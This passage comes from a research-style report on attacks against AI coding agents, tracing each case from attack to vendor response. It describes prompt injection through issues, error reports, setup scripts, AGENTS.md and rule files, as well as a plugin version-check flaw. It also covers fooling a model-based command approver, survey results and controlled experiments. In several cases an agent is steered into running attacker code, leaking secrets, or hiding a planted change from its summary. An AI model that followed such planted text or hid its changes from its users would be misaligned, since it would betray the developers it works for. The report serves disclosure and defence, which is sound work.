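The vendor also has to block every way for the data to leave. After Anthropic turned off the public run summary, RyotaK found that a command for viewing issues could send a secret to an outside server as part of a web address. Anthropic then wrapped the command in a script that accepts only an issue number. This was a better kind of repair because the script allows one action and rejects everything else. Even so, by June RyotaK had reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

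Guan concludes that projects should list the tools, secrets and network access an agent may use, instead of those it may not. This is sensible advice, but such a list can still be too broad. Anthropic's list of permitted sites included all of Hugging Face, where strangers can publish files, when the agent presumably needed only a small part of it. MITRE classifies the resulting flaw as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs. A strict list is also useless if the harness ignores it, as happened with Gemini CLI.

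Hiding secrets from the agent's own commands is not enough either, because another process on the same machine may still hold them, as happened with both Copilot and Gemini CLI. Keeping a secret in a separate container, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows does with the model company's key, is more reliable. But it could not have prevented GitLost, because the customer wanted the agent to read the confidential material.

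## Demonstrated flaws in agents that install packages and load plugins

GitHub's Agentic Workflows can keep a key away from the agent because GitHub designed the environment the agent runs in. Many programmers also use agents on their own computers, where nobody has separated the secrets as carefully. An agent there may install packages, load plugins and set up unfamiliar projects, all of which can run a stranger's code.

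Researchers have published five notable demonstrations of attacks on agents that install packages and load plugins. Four depended on a model acting on text it should not have trusted. The fifth, Plugin4Shell, exploited a missing check in the harness and would have worked no matter how well the model resisted manipulation.

### Acting with the developer's permissions

A workflow agent usually runs on a temporary machine and gets its authority from the tokens its workflow can reach, while an agent on a developer's computer normally acts with the developer's access. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* warns that a single successful attack on the latter kind of agent can therefore do as much harm as a compromised developer machine. The attacker might find keys to private repositories and cloud accounts or, on a maintainer's laptop, a token for publishing packages.

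A developer who installs a plugin may also be agreeing to more than they realise. A plugin can bundle instructions for the agent with commands, scripts and connections to outside services. Red Hat (2026) points out that one part can call another, which calls a third, and that all of them inherit the developer's permissions. The developer approves the installation once, without considering each part.

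These agents are harder to attack than workflows in some ways. A stranger can start an exposed issue-sorting agent at any time by opening an issue, but has to wait for a developer to install a plugin, open a project or ask about an error, and the developer may be watching. However, the attacker's text can arrive through a dependency, a setup guide or the company's own monitoring tool, which a developer is less likely to suspect than a stranger's bug report.

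### Plugin4Shell and the missing version check

Developers find plugins for their agents in marketplaces, catalogues that tell the agent where to download each plugin. A plugin's owner could change it after the marketplace has reviewed it, so the marketplace can pin the plugin to a commit, an exact version of the code with its own long identifier. The agent should then install only that version.

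In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up versions to make the request return different code. The agent would then install the attacker's code and report that it had installed the reviewed version.

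This attack didn't require a model to read or be misled by anything, so the fix is simple. Constantin (2026) estimates in *Plugin4Shell* that it takes one line of code. The agent compares what it has downloaded with the pinned identifier and stops if they differ. Unlike a defence against prompt injection, this check doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is.

A marketplace cannot fix the flaw in the agent, because the error happens on the user's computer after the marketplace's part is finished. It could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects the kind of name that creates the ambiguity. AIR objects that this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support and would not stop a second version of the attack, which affects Gemini CLI.

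#### What "zero-click" means here

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" and says it requires no user interaction, but the victim must already have installed the plugin. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could submit a harmless plugin, wait for the marketplace to review and pin a harmless update, and then substitute malicious code. Users who had installed the plugin months earlier would receive that code without doing anything.

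The attacker also needs control of a plugin's repository, either as its owner or by taking it over. AIR's earlier research suggests that this is realistic. AIR says a malicious add-on it built reached more than 26,000 agents, and takeovers of the repositories behind 925 other add-ons affected 134,000. However, the main version of Plugin4Shell would have worked only on repositories outside GitHub, so these figures cannot be used to estimate its reach.

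The same restriction weakens the claim in AIR's headline that the flaw affected millions of agents. Millions of people may well have used a vulnerable program, but far fewer would have had a plugin from a suitable host whose owner turned malicious or lost control of it. Sakis, citing The Register, says there was no known attack.

AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because AIR had already attacked the same distribution system in its own research on hijacked add-ons. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for add-ons, and says that neither left its customers exposed. The technical finding has support apart from these claims, since two vendors changed their products in response to it.

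#### Four vendors, two fixes

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September. The table combines those findings with GitHub's reply, which Sakis reports.

| Agent | First fixed version | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June but left it out of the release notes |
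| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub said that its platform blocks the names the attack needs |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it had deprecated the product and would not patch it |

GitHub's reply is accurate for plugins it hosts, but Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. In its documentation, GitHub stated more broadly that later changes to a plugin's repository would not affect a pinned plugin. Users who relied on that statement could not have known that their agent wasn't checking for such changes.

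Google's decision is understandable because it is retiring Gemini CLI, and it had moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Gemini CLI has no safe version, so replacing it is the only complete remedy.

Anthropic was the quickest to act, but its release notes mentioned scrolling and connection problems, not a security fix. There was a reasonable argument for silence in June, when the other three products were still vulnerable and a detailed note might have helped an attacker. That argument no longer applied after AIR published the flaw, yet Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry for the flaw in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Companies that use such records to decide which updates are urgent could easily have missed this fix.

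Agents have also trusted Git settings that arrive with a project. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws that let these settings run an attacker's commands through seven coding agents. Four of the flaws were still unpatched at publication.

### Instructions in an error report

Many companies use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from their software so programmers can find out why it crashed. A programmer may ask an agent to look up a recent error in Sentry and fix it. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) showed that an outsider could use this to run code on the programmer's computer. Tenet named the technique "agentjacking".

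Tenet submitted a fake error report through Sentry's public interfaces, without breaking into anything. The report contained instructions written as advice on fixing the error. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, an agent could not distinguish these instructions from Sentry's own guidance. An agent that accepted the advice ran the attacker's commands with the programmer's permissions.

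This is the same kind of prompt injection as the attacks through GitHub issues, but the source is more misleading. An issue plainly comes from whoever opened it, but an error report comes from a tool that the company chose and connected to the agent, so it looks like internal information even when an outsider wrote all of it. A maintainer who had stopped an agent from reading strangers' issues might never think to restrict its access to error reports.

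Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on injected text. The organisations are possible targets, not victims, because an attack also needs a programmer to ask an agent about the error and the agent to act on the injected text. Neither figure gives a success rate, and dividing one by the other wouldn't either, because the first counts organisations and the second counts agents.

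Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agentjacking Exploits Sentry Logs to Hijack Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* says that Sentry declined to fix the problem on its platform. This is weak evidence, because the article also calls Tenet's research an "active exploit campaign", while Tenet describes a demonstration. Still, a refusal would not be surprising. Sentry could remove some suspicious text, but it has to accept reports from software it does not control, and the useful parts of those reports are often free text. The company that connects an agent to Sentry can do more, such as having the agent read errors in a session that cannot run commands.

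### A repository with no malicious code in it

Later the same month, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, attacked Claude Code through a repository with normal setup instructions and no malicious code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how Claude Code began to set up the project, encountered an error and followed the recovery step in the error message. That step ran a script, which fetched the researchers' command from a record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. The command gave them interactive control of the computer with the developer's permissions.

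Neither a person nor a scanner inspecting the repository would have found anything obviously wrong. The attacker could also change the command at any time without touching the repository. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said the command was three steps removed from anything Claude Code had evaluated. The agent judged whether to follow an error message without seeing what the script would fetch.

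Hall and Engelbrecht class this as indirect prompt injection, meaning that the agent found the misleading text while working instead of receiving it from the user. The cruder attacks on workflow agents used text that instructed the agent to abandon its task, whereas Claude Code was still trying to do what the developer had asked. A model trained to notice orders that conflict with the user's request would have found little conflict here, because running a project's recommended repair command is a normal part of setup.

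A developer working by hand might have made the same mistake, since programmers often run setup scripts they have not read. The agent makes the attack easier by handling the error itself, when the developer might otherwise have become suspicious. SecurityWeek says that attackers could distribute such a repository through job advertisements, tutorials or messages. The attack works only if the agent tries to set up the project and accepts the suggested repair, so SecurityWeek overstates the risk when it says that the repository would affect everyone who opened it with Claude Code.

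Anthropic has no obvious bug to patch, because the agent used tools it had permission to use. Running the setup in a disposable environment without the developer's keys would limit the damage, whatever command the script fetched. Blocking unexpected network connections would also help, although setting up a project usually requires some downloads.

The AI Now Institute built an attack that could misdirect a coding agent into running an attacker's code while assessing an outside library. The user only had to ask the agent to assess the library's code. The institute tested the attack on Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and on Codex, running GPT-5.5. Agents that check software for malicious code therefore need the same isolation as agents that install it.

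### A dependency that gave Codex new instructions

In the Sentry and 0DIN attacks, misleading text led the agent to run an attacker's code. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, examined an attack in which the attacker's code ran first and then planted the text. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library that a project already depended on. When the library ran during a build and detected Codex, it wrote its own version of the project's instruction file, AGENTS.md.

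The researchers then asked Codex to change a greeting in the program. Codex did so, but it also followed instructions in the planted file and added a five-minute delay to the program's main function. The file also contained an instruction to leave the delay out of the summary of the change. Pinkston (2026), in *NVIDIA Red Team Exposes AI Coding Agent Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex*, adds that the new code contained comments instructing other AI tools not to mention the delay either. Pinkston calls the result a hidden backdoor, but the researchers inserted only a delay, presumably as a harmless substitute for something worse.

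NVIDIA reported the attack on 1 July 2025, and OpenAI closed the report on 19 August without making changes, reasoning that the attack added little to what a compromised dependency could already do. NVIDIA accepted this as fair, since a library that can write AGENTS.md can also run its own code. The malware in the compromised Nx releases, for example, could search victims' computers with or without their AI tools.

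Even so, the agent gives the attacker two advantages. The harmful change becomes part of the project's own source code, so it would remain after the maintainers removed the bad dependency. It also arrives alongside edits that a developer requested, with a summary that describes only those edits. A reviewer who read every altered line would still see the delay. The attack works best on teams that rely on summaries because their agents produce more code than the team can read.

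The demonstration is therefore good evidence that attackers have a new way to stay in a project, but only weak evidence of a new way to get in. OpenAI's decision is defensible as a judgment about whether Codex gave the attacker additional access, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the instruction file unprotected. A harness could warn the user when a build has changed that file, or ignore the new version until a person approves it.

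In a separate demonstration, Backslash Security attacked Codex through an instruction file. The text it used no longer works, but Backslash says the underlying weakness remains because Codex applies its safety checks more strictly in some modes than in others. Backslash advises users never to run the unattended mode on a repository they did not write. That would rule out much of the work people want such an agent to do, but it is sensible if the agent has access to valuable credentials.

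NVIDIA's recommendations include pinning dependencies to exact versions, limiting which files an agent can access and having a security agent examine changes that other agents propose. The first two do not depend on a model's judgement. The third might catch a strange delay, but the security agent would also read the comments telling AI tools not to mention it.

### When the approver is also a model

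Coding agents usually ask for permission before they do something risky, such as installing a package from the internet. NVIDIA warns that developers get used to these requests and approve them without looking. Vendors have responded by letting a second model answer some of the requests. OpenAI calls this feature "Approve-for-me" in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar "auto mode".

PromptArmor's *Codex 'Auto-review' Agent Runs Malware* tested OpenAI's version. A user asked Codex to help sort GitHub issues, one of which came from an outside contributor and contained a single line that GitHub does not display. The line led Codex to ask to install a malicious package. Codex normally works in a sandbox, so it needed extra permissions, and its request went to the approving model instead of the user. The model approved the request, and the package ran its own code outside the sandbox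 with all the user's privileges.

PromptArmor says this is not a security vulnerability, because vendors offer the mode to users who accept some risk in return for convenience. It quotes OpenAI's warning that the mode is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and a similar caution from Anthropic. Organisations can turn the mode off in both products. PromptArmor doesn't report which version of Codex it used or how many attempts it made, so the test shows that the approver can fail but not how often.

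#### How much a second opinion is worth

A second model that approves an agent's requests is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the agent obeys one hidden instruction in ten, and the approver wrongly accepts one harmful request in ten. If these failures were unrelated, one attempt in a hundred would succeed. If every text that misled the agent also misled the approver, the rate would still be one in ten. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, and a single demonstration is not enough to estimate it.

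PromptArmor argues that prompt injection can influence a model that approves requests as well as the agent that makes them. Its test does not show whether this happened. The hidden line may have influenced the approving model, or the model may have approved the command because it looked like an ordinary package installation. The malicious part was inside the package, so the model could not have detected it from the command alone.

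These two explanations call for different remedies. If the hidden text influenced the approver, the harness could show it only the user's original request and the proposed command. The approver might then flag that sorting issues doesn't obviously require a new package. But it would lose information that sometimes explains why an unusual command is necessary, so it would probably refuse more legitimate requests.

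If the approver failed because it had too little information about the package, giving it less to read would not help. The harness could instead allow only packages the project already uses, at versions the maintainers have pinned, and refer anything else to a person. This rule would have stopped PromptArmor's attack however persuasive the hidden line was. It would also produce far fewer requests than asking about every command, so the person would be more likely to read them.

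A model that reviews commands still has some value when no such rule is practical, since it may reject a clearly destructive command that a tired developer would accept. But it is a poor replacement for a sandbox, because its approval allows the command to leave the sandbox. In PromptArmor's test, Codex could not have installed the package with elevated privileges without the second model's approval.

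## How common the flaw is in public repositories

The best estimate of how common the flaw is comes from a May 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues. They examined 13,392 public workflows that use AI components and judged 496 of them, about 3.7 percent, exploitable. In most of these, a script trusted the answer of a model that had no tools. Outside text could steer an agent with tools in only 103 workflows, about 0.8 percent of the total.

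### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

Wang and colleagues used taint analysis, which traces where untrusted data can go in a program without running the program. Suppose a library lets visitors suggest books on a web form, and a program prints each suggestion on a label. The analysis marks whatever the visitor types as tainted. When the program adds "Requested by a reader" to the suggestion, the combined text is also tainted because it contains the visitor's words. If that text can reach the printer, the tool reports a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive operation. It reports nothing if the program first rejects any title that isn't in the library's catalogue.

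The researchers' tool, TaintAWI, starts from text that outsiders can write, such as an issue title, and checks for two patterns. In what they call Prompt-to-Agent, the text could steer how an agent uses its tools. In Prompt-to-Script, the text could influence a model's answer, which a later script uses to change something. Some workflows contain both, as OpenAI's labeller for Codex did.

Ordinary taint analysis has trouble tracking data through a model, because a model doesn't copy its prompt into its answer the way an ordinary program copies its input. TaintAWI therefore treats the whole answer as tainted whenever any part of the prompt is. Without this rule, it found only 103 of the 496 cases, so about four-fifths of the survey's result depends on the assumption that a stranger who can influence a prompt can also influence the answer. This assumption is easy to accept when the model writes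 a free-form summary, but less so when it picks one word from a short list.

TaintAWI then discards paths that outsiders cannot reach because of a restriction on who can start the model. A warning in the prompt to ignore malicious instructions doesn't count as a restriction. Of 881 workflows with a tainted path, 362 had an effective restriction. The vendor's AI component supplied it in 335 of these workflows, and maintainers had written one into the workflow in 56 (some had both).

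### One component and one template

TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows, and the researchers rejected 23 of them after reviewing each by hand. Of the remaining 496, 343 were previously unknown, and 153 had already been reported by other people but were still unfixed. The attacker's text could enter through an issue's title or body in 429 cases, through pull requests in 50, and through comments in 24. The Prompt-to-Script pattern appeared in 419 cases and Prompt-to-Agent in 103; 26 cases had both.

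The flaw was very unevenly distributed. GitHub's AI Inference accounted for 393 cases. Dividing the paper's case count by its workflow count gives an approximate rate for each main component.

| Component | Workflows using it | Exploitable cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, base version | 227 | 20 | 9% |
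| OpenAI's Codex | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, standard version | 5,212 | 13 | 0.25% |

Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* confirms that only the two components with the lowest rates have a built-in check on who may call them. Anthropic's base version has no such check, and its rate was about 35 times that of the standard version. The missing check is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because maintainers may choose the base version for different jobs.

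Wang and colleagues also examined 1,033 components identified as AI-assisted through GitHub's Marketplace or their own searches, and found that only 21 offered explicit control over who may call them. This count overstates the problem, because 301 of the components had no language model, and the standard Claude and Codex components, which do have the control, appear in roughly two-fifths of the workflows surveyed.

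Copying explains part of AI Inference's high rate. Even after GitHub corrected its template for summarising issues, 93 of the 519 flagged workflows still used the old version. A project that starts from a template gets its own copy, which doesn't change when GitHub fixes the original. All 93 workflows are exposed because of the same mistake by GitHub.

Google's faulty example spread in the same way. The researchers found more than 100 workflows that had adopted it or a close variant, yet only 31 confirmed cases used Google's component. Some copies may have added restrictions, but the researchers don't explain why the two counts differ.

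### What "exploitable" means

Wang and colleagues called a workflow exploitable if an outsider's text could reach a sensitive operation and they could see nothing that would block it. They did not attack the 496 workflows, and the model might still refuse the attacker's instructions. They also acknowledge that a path may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow always fails.

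Some of the projects were probably inactive. The researchers prioritised 187 of the 343 new cases for disclosure, choosing repositories with at least one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or at least one recorded successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither. Their workflows have the same flaw, but an attacker would gain little from exploiting most of them.

The possible damage also varied widely. In 391 cases, the workflow could change something on GitHub, which includes adding a label or comment as well as more serious edits. In 307, it ran commands or tools, and in 81 it wrote files. The survey counts a workflow that could mislabel a bug report the same as one that could leak a token, so it is better evidence of how often projects make the mistake than of how many releases are at risk.

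The true number could be higher because the survey left out some repositories and workflows. It covered only public repositories, although the main route it measured is mostly closed in private ones because strangers cannot open issues there. It also included only workflows that name a known AI component. Some projects instead start an agent with an ordinary command, and this is becoming more common. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found that vendors' dedicated components accounted for 73.9 percent of newly detected agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 but only 42.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

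The number may have risen or fallen since May. Some projects have fixed their workflows, and others have stopped using agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 44 percent of repositories that adopt an agent workflow no longer have one a year later. New projects have also adopted agents, and some will have copied old examples.

### Reporting the flaws

The researchers prioritised 187 cases and formally reported 85 of them. The other 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a vulnerability. Describing the flaw in a public issue would have revealed it to attackers, so the researchers left out the details and asked the maintainers to provide a private channel.

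By the time the paper was published, 26 of the reports had received responses. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the flaws and accepted three more without yet fixing them, and Google and OpenAI had acknowledged the other two reports. The fixed projects include nnU-Net, xtuner and a mobile security testing guide from OWASP, a foundation that publishes advice on secure software, so people who know about security make this mistake too.

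Nearly all the maintainers who replied agreed that something was wrong, which supports the researchers' judgement. But maintainers who disagreed may have ignored the report. Few maintainers replied, so most of the 496 workflows were probably still exposed when the paper appeared.

### How other scanners compared

Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. Two look specifically for prompt injection, and the other two, Argus and GitHub's CodeQL, are general taint analysers.

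| Tool | Alerts | Confirmed cases found, out of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 |

The comparison greatly favours TaintAWI. The researchers built the list of 496 cases from TaintAWI's own alerts, so it was certain to find all of them. They also gave Argus and CodeQL their list of prompt inputs but not their rule for following a model's answer into a later script. None of the four other tools found any Prompt-to-Script cases, which make up most of the list. The best of them found 78 of the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases.

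To look for cases that TaintAWI had missed, the researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other four tools had raised, 100 from each, and found 13 genuine flaws. Those tools raised roughly 5,800 such alerts. If the same proportion were genuine, the alerts would include about 190 more cases, or fewer if several tools flagged the same workflow. That would raise the survey's estimate from 3.7 percent to at most about 5 percent, not counting flaws that every tool missed.

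The other tools also raised many more alerts per confirmed case. Some of those alerts may point to real flaws of another kind, but a maintainer would still have to read them all. TaintAWI analysed the whole collection in just over 12 minutes on one large server, so regular checks would take little computing time, but an attacker could run a similar search just as easily.

GitHub has since added a prompt injection check to CodeQL, announced in July in *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026). The check, listed under JavaScript and TypeScript, looks for programs that put a user's text into a model's system prompt. This helps people who build chatbots, but a workflow file that passes a stranger's issue to an agent is a different problem.

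### How many workflow agents are in use

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's component, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. These figures are several times those in the May survey by Wang and colleagues, but growth may not explain the whole difference. The survey excluded forks (copies of other repositories) and duplicates, whereas the September figures are raw search totals.

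Applying the survey's overall rate of 3.7 percent to the new totals would be a mistake, because its rate for Anthropic's component was much lower. At that lower rate, the 30,300 files that mention the component would include about 75 exploitable workflows, rather than about 1,100. Even the estimate of 75 assumes that the component's check on callers works, which RyotaK showed was not always true before January 2026.

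GitHub Agentic Workflows, which the survey did not target, has also spread widely. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, counted 4,533 files generated by the product in 1,528 repositories. They labelled the instructions in a sample of these workflows and found that only 9.4 percent explicitly mentioned defending against prompt injection. The product's main protections are in its harness, so the lack of such instructions matters less.

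*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25,014 such files in 5,051 repositories, including forks. Only 6,040 of the workflows had left log files in the 90 days to 21 September. Of those, 4,766 had run on a schedule and 304 in response to an issue. A scheduled agent may still read strangers' issues, but a stranger cannot start it at will. The number of files is therefore a poor measure of how many agents outsiders can reach.

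Ogenrwot and colleagues provide the newest scan and the best evidence of how common workflow agents are, because they selected projects without regard to whether the projects used AI. They started with about 197,000 active projects that had at least 300 recorded changes. About 3.2 percent had used an agent in a workflow at some point, compared with 7.9 percent of projects less than a year old.

In early October, these projects had 9,265 agent workflows. Of those that an issue or comment could start, 85 percent restricted who could trigger them, but only 19 percent stated what the workflow's token was allowed to do. The rest relied on the repository's default settings, which may not be strict. The researchers also found 327 workflows that used the risky trigger behind the Nx attack, and only 55 percent of those restricted who could start them. They caution that these counts are not definitive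 security assessments, and they did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the workflows.

### How often outsiders try

Attempts to exploit agents appear much rarer than exposed workflows. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent would still receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Eleven were nearly identical issues that one account posted in its own repositories to lure other people's agents.

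This figure is a minimum because the researchers counted only hidden text. They would not have counted the attack on Cline, which put its instruction in a visible issue title. Their data also included every new issue and pull request from June to September 2026 but only a sample of earlier activity.

Most items on GitHub never reach an agent, so the rate of one in 3.3 million doesn't measure the risk to projects that use agents. The targets are more informative. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent the project ran, usually one that sorted issues, and nine named that agent's own tools or output fields. The attackers had evidently read the workflow first. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies, including two on OpenAI's Codex labeller in April 2026, a month before Wang and colleagues published their paper.

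Some of the attackers may have been researchers or bounty hunters, since six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because the same services can receive real secrets. They did not establish whether any of the 43 attacks succeeded against the live project.

The text of a failed attack can remain a risk. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden instructions intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that the project adopts later could still read it.

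## Controlled experiments on workflow agents and their defences

The hidden instructions still online at GitHub endanger only agents that would obey them. Experiments can show which agents would, because researchers can change the model, where the text appears or the defence while keeping everything else the same. In the most relevant experiments, Isbarov and colleagues used the GitInject framework to attack workflow agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. In eleven attacks, they tried to steal credentials, mislead a code review, uncover private repositories or run up the owner's bill.

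### Why the researchers ran real workflows

For each run, GitInject creates a new repository, installs the workflow and submits the attack as an ordinary pull request, issue or comment. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. GitInject checks what happened, for instance whether a secret appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository. An attack on a review succeeds when the agent fails to mention a flaw. No simple check can detect that omission, so a model graded these reviews, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

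Most earlier tests simulate the agent's tools, returning a made-up or prepared reply when the agent asks to run a command. Isbarov and colleagues compared three of these simulators with live runs. They counted 14 attack channels that worked, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. AgentDojo missed 10 of them, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu each missed all 14.

The simulators missed real attacks because their runners lacked data that real runners hold. On GitHub, the step that downloads a project's code can leave an access token on the runner's disk. A simulated runner has no such token, so a model that obeys the attacker finds nothing and the simulator records a failed attack. Real sandboxes also hide some secrets from the agent and block connections to outside servers. The simulators did neither, which caused AgentDojo's false alarms.

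A single accuracy score would have hidden all this. InjecAgent and ToolEmu detected nothing, yet they agreed with the live result on 79.7 percent of channels, compared with 73.9 percent for AgentDojo. Because 55 of the 69 channels failed on GitHub, a program that always predicted failure would also have scored 79.7 percent.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the simulators, because the 69 channels came from only ten attack tasks, six of which the researchers chose because they depended on details of a live runner.

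Live runs also exposed a false lead. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and it proposed one against an agent that repairs failing tests. When they submitted the change from the repository owner's account, the attack worked in all five runs and moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. When they used an outsider's account, the workflow never started. This is because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needs if a change comes from an outside copy of the project, and a simulator without that rule would have reported a serious flaw.

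### The same request by two routes

An outsider can get text to the reviewing agent by opening a pull request. The workflow may copy the pull request's description into the prompt as material for the task. If the proposed change contains an instruction file, the harness loads it before the review begins.

Isbarov and colleagues describe this as a difference in trust level. The model receives the description with the trust of a user's message and the instruction file with the trust of the operator who set up the agent, even though the outsider has the same authority in both cases.

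The table shows how many attacks worked by each route. It leaves out the attack that only runs up costs.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
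| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused everything in the pull request or issue, but seven followed the instruction file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. The table also omits Cline's agent, which the researchers ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The agent revealed the names of the owner's private repositories in response to a request in an issue.

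The researchers sent the same requests through the description and through the instruction file, so they could separate the effect of the route from that of the wording. In 10 of the 14 comparisons for the seven models that obeyed instruction files, the request worked only through the file. All three Gemini models, for example, refused in every run to reveal Google's key when the request was in the description, but revealed it in every run when the request was in the instruction file. That theft also required the altered trigger that gave outsiders' pull requests access to secrets.

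One attack misled Claude's review without needing any secrets. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and an instruction file that put that kind of flaw outside the scope of the review. Claude wrote that the code in question was handled appropriately and raised only minor points. Without the instruction file, it found the flaw. GitHub's usual precaution of withholding secrets from outsiders' pull requests therefore doesn't prevent this attack, and the misleading review would look ordinary and competent to a maintainer.

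Claude did better as the reviewer at ambient-code, where it refused to follow an instruction file from the hackerbot-claw account that told it to vandalise the project. But that reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6, which Isbarov and colleagues did not test, and the attacker's text was much cruder than theirs. Either difference could explain the refusal.

The mistake is to load the guidance file from a change that nobody has accepted yet. Once a harness has loaded a stranger's file as the owners' guidance, the model cannot reliably identify its author. Lowering the file's status would not be a good solution, because a project's real conventions need enough authority for the agent to follow them.

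The weakness also exists outside GitHub. The researchers wrote similar Claude workflows for GitLab and Hugging Face, and two instruction-file attacks worked in all five runs on each platform. The same requests failed on GitHub and GitLab when placed in the description. On Hugging Face, one of them worked in all five runs and the other in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent gave the description the same status as the instruction file, but they did not confirm this.

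### How much five runs can show

The researchers ran each attack five times against each model. On GitHub, every attack either worked all five times or failed all five times, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The researchers calculated that the true rate could be as high as 43.4 percent after five failures, or as low as 56.6 percent after five successes.

An attack with a 10 percent chance of working on each attempt would fail five times in a row about 59 percent of the time, so the table would probably list it as a failure.

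The consistency of the results is somewhat reassuring. None of the more than 50 combinations of attack, workflow and model on GitHub gave a mixed result. If many of these attacks had worked about half the time, some combinations would almost certainly have produced two or three successes. Middling success rates are therefore unlikely, but low ones remain possible, and they are enough for an attacker who keeps trying.

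Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on exact wording. They had a model write ten paraphrases of two attacks for each route and tried every version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the paraphrases placed in the instruction file worked, and none of those placed in the description did. This is good evidence that the route matters for that model, but little evidence about the others.

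The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not cover Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, or any GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, so its results don't show how current models would treat a stranger's instruction file. The products may also have changed, because the researchers reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing.

### Rule files in coding editors

Programmers also download "rule files", which tell the agents in their code editors how to write code for a particular language or framework. People share these files in public collections. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when somebody has tampered with one.

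Researchers wrote 314 harmful requests based on 70 techniques in MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods and added them, one at a time, to ordinary rule files. They then had Cursor or GitHub Copilot reorganise a project's code and recorded which commands the agent ran. When Cursor chose the model automatically, 66.9 to 84.1 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project.

On one project, the researchers tried the same two models in both editors. The paper gives two figures for Gemini in Cursor.

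| Model | Attacks that worked in Cursor | Attacks that worked in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% | 41.1% |

Both models were considerably safer in Copilot. Gemini was the safer model in Copilot but not in Cursor. Assessing a model's safety therefore makes little sense without considering the harness it runs in. The study does not establish what Copilot did differently.

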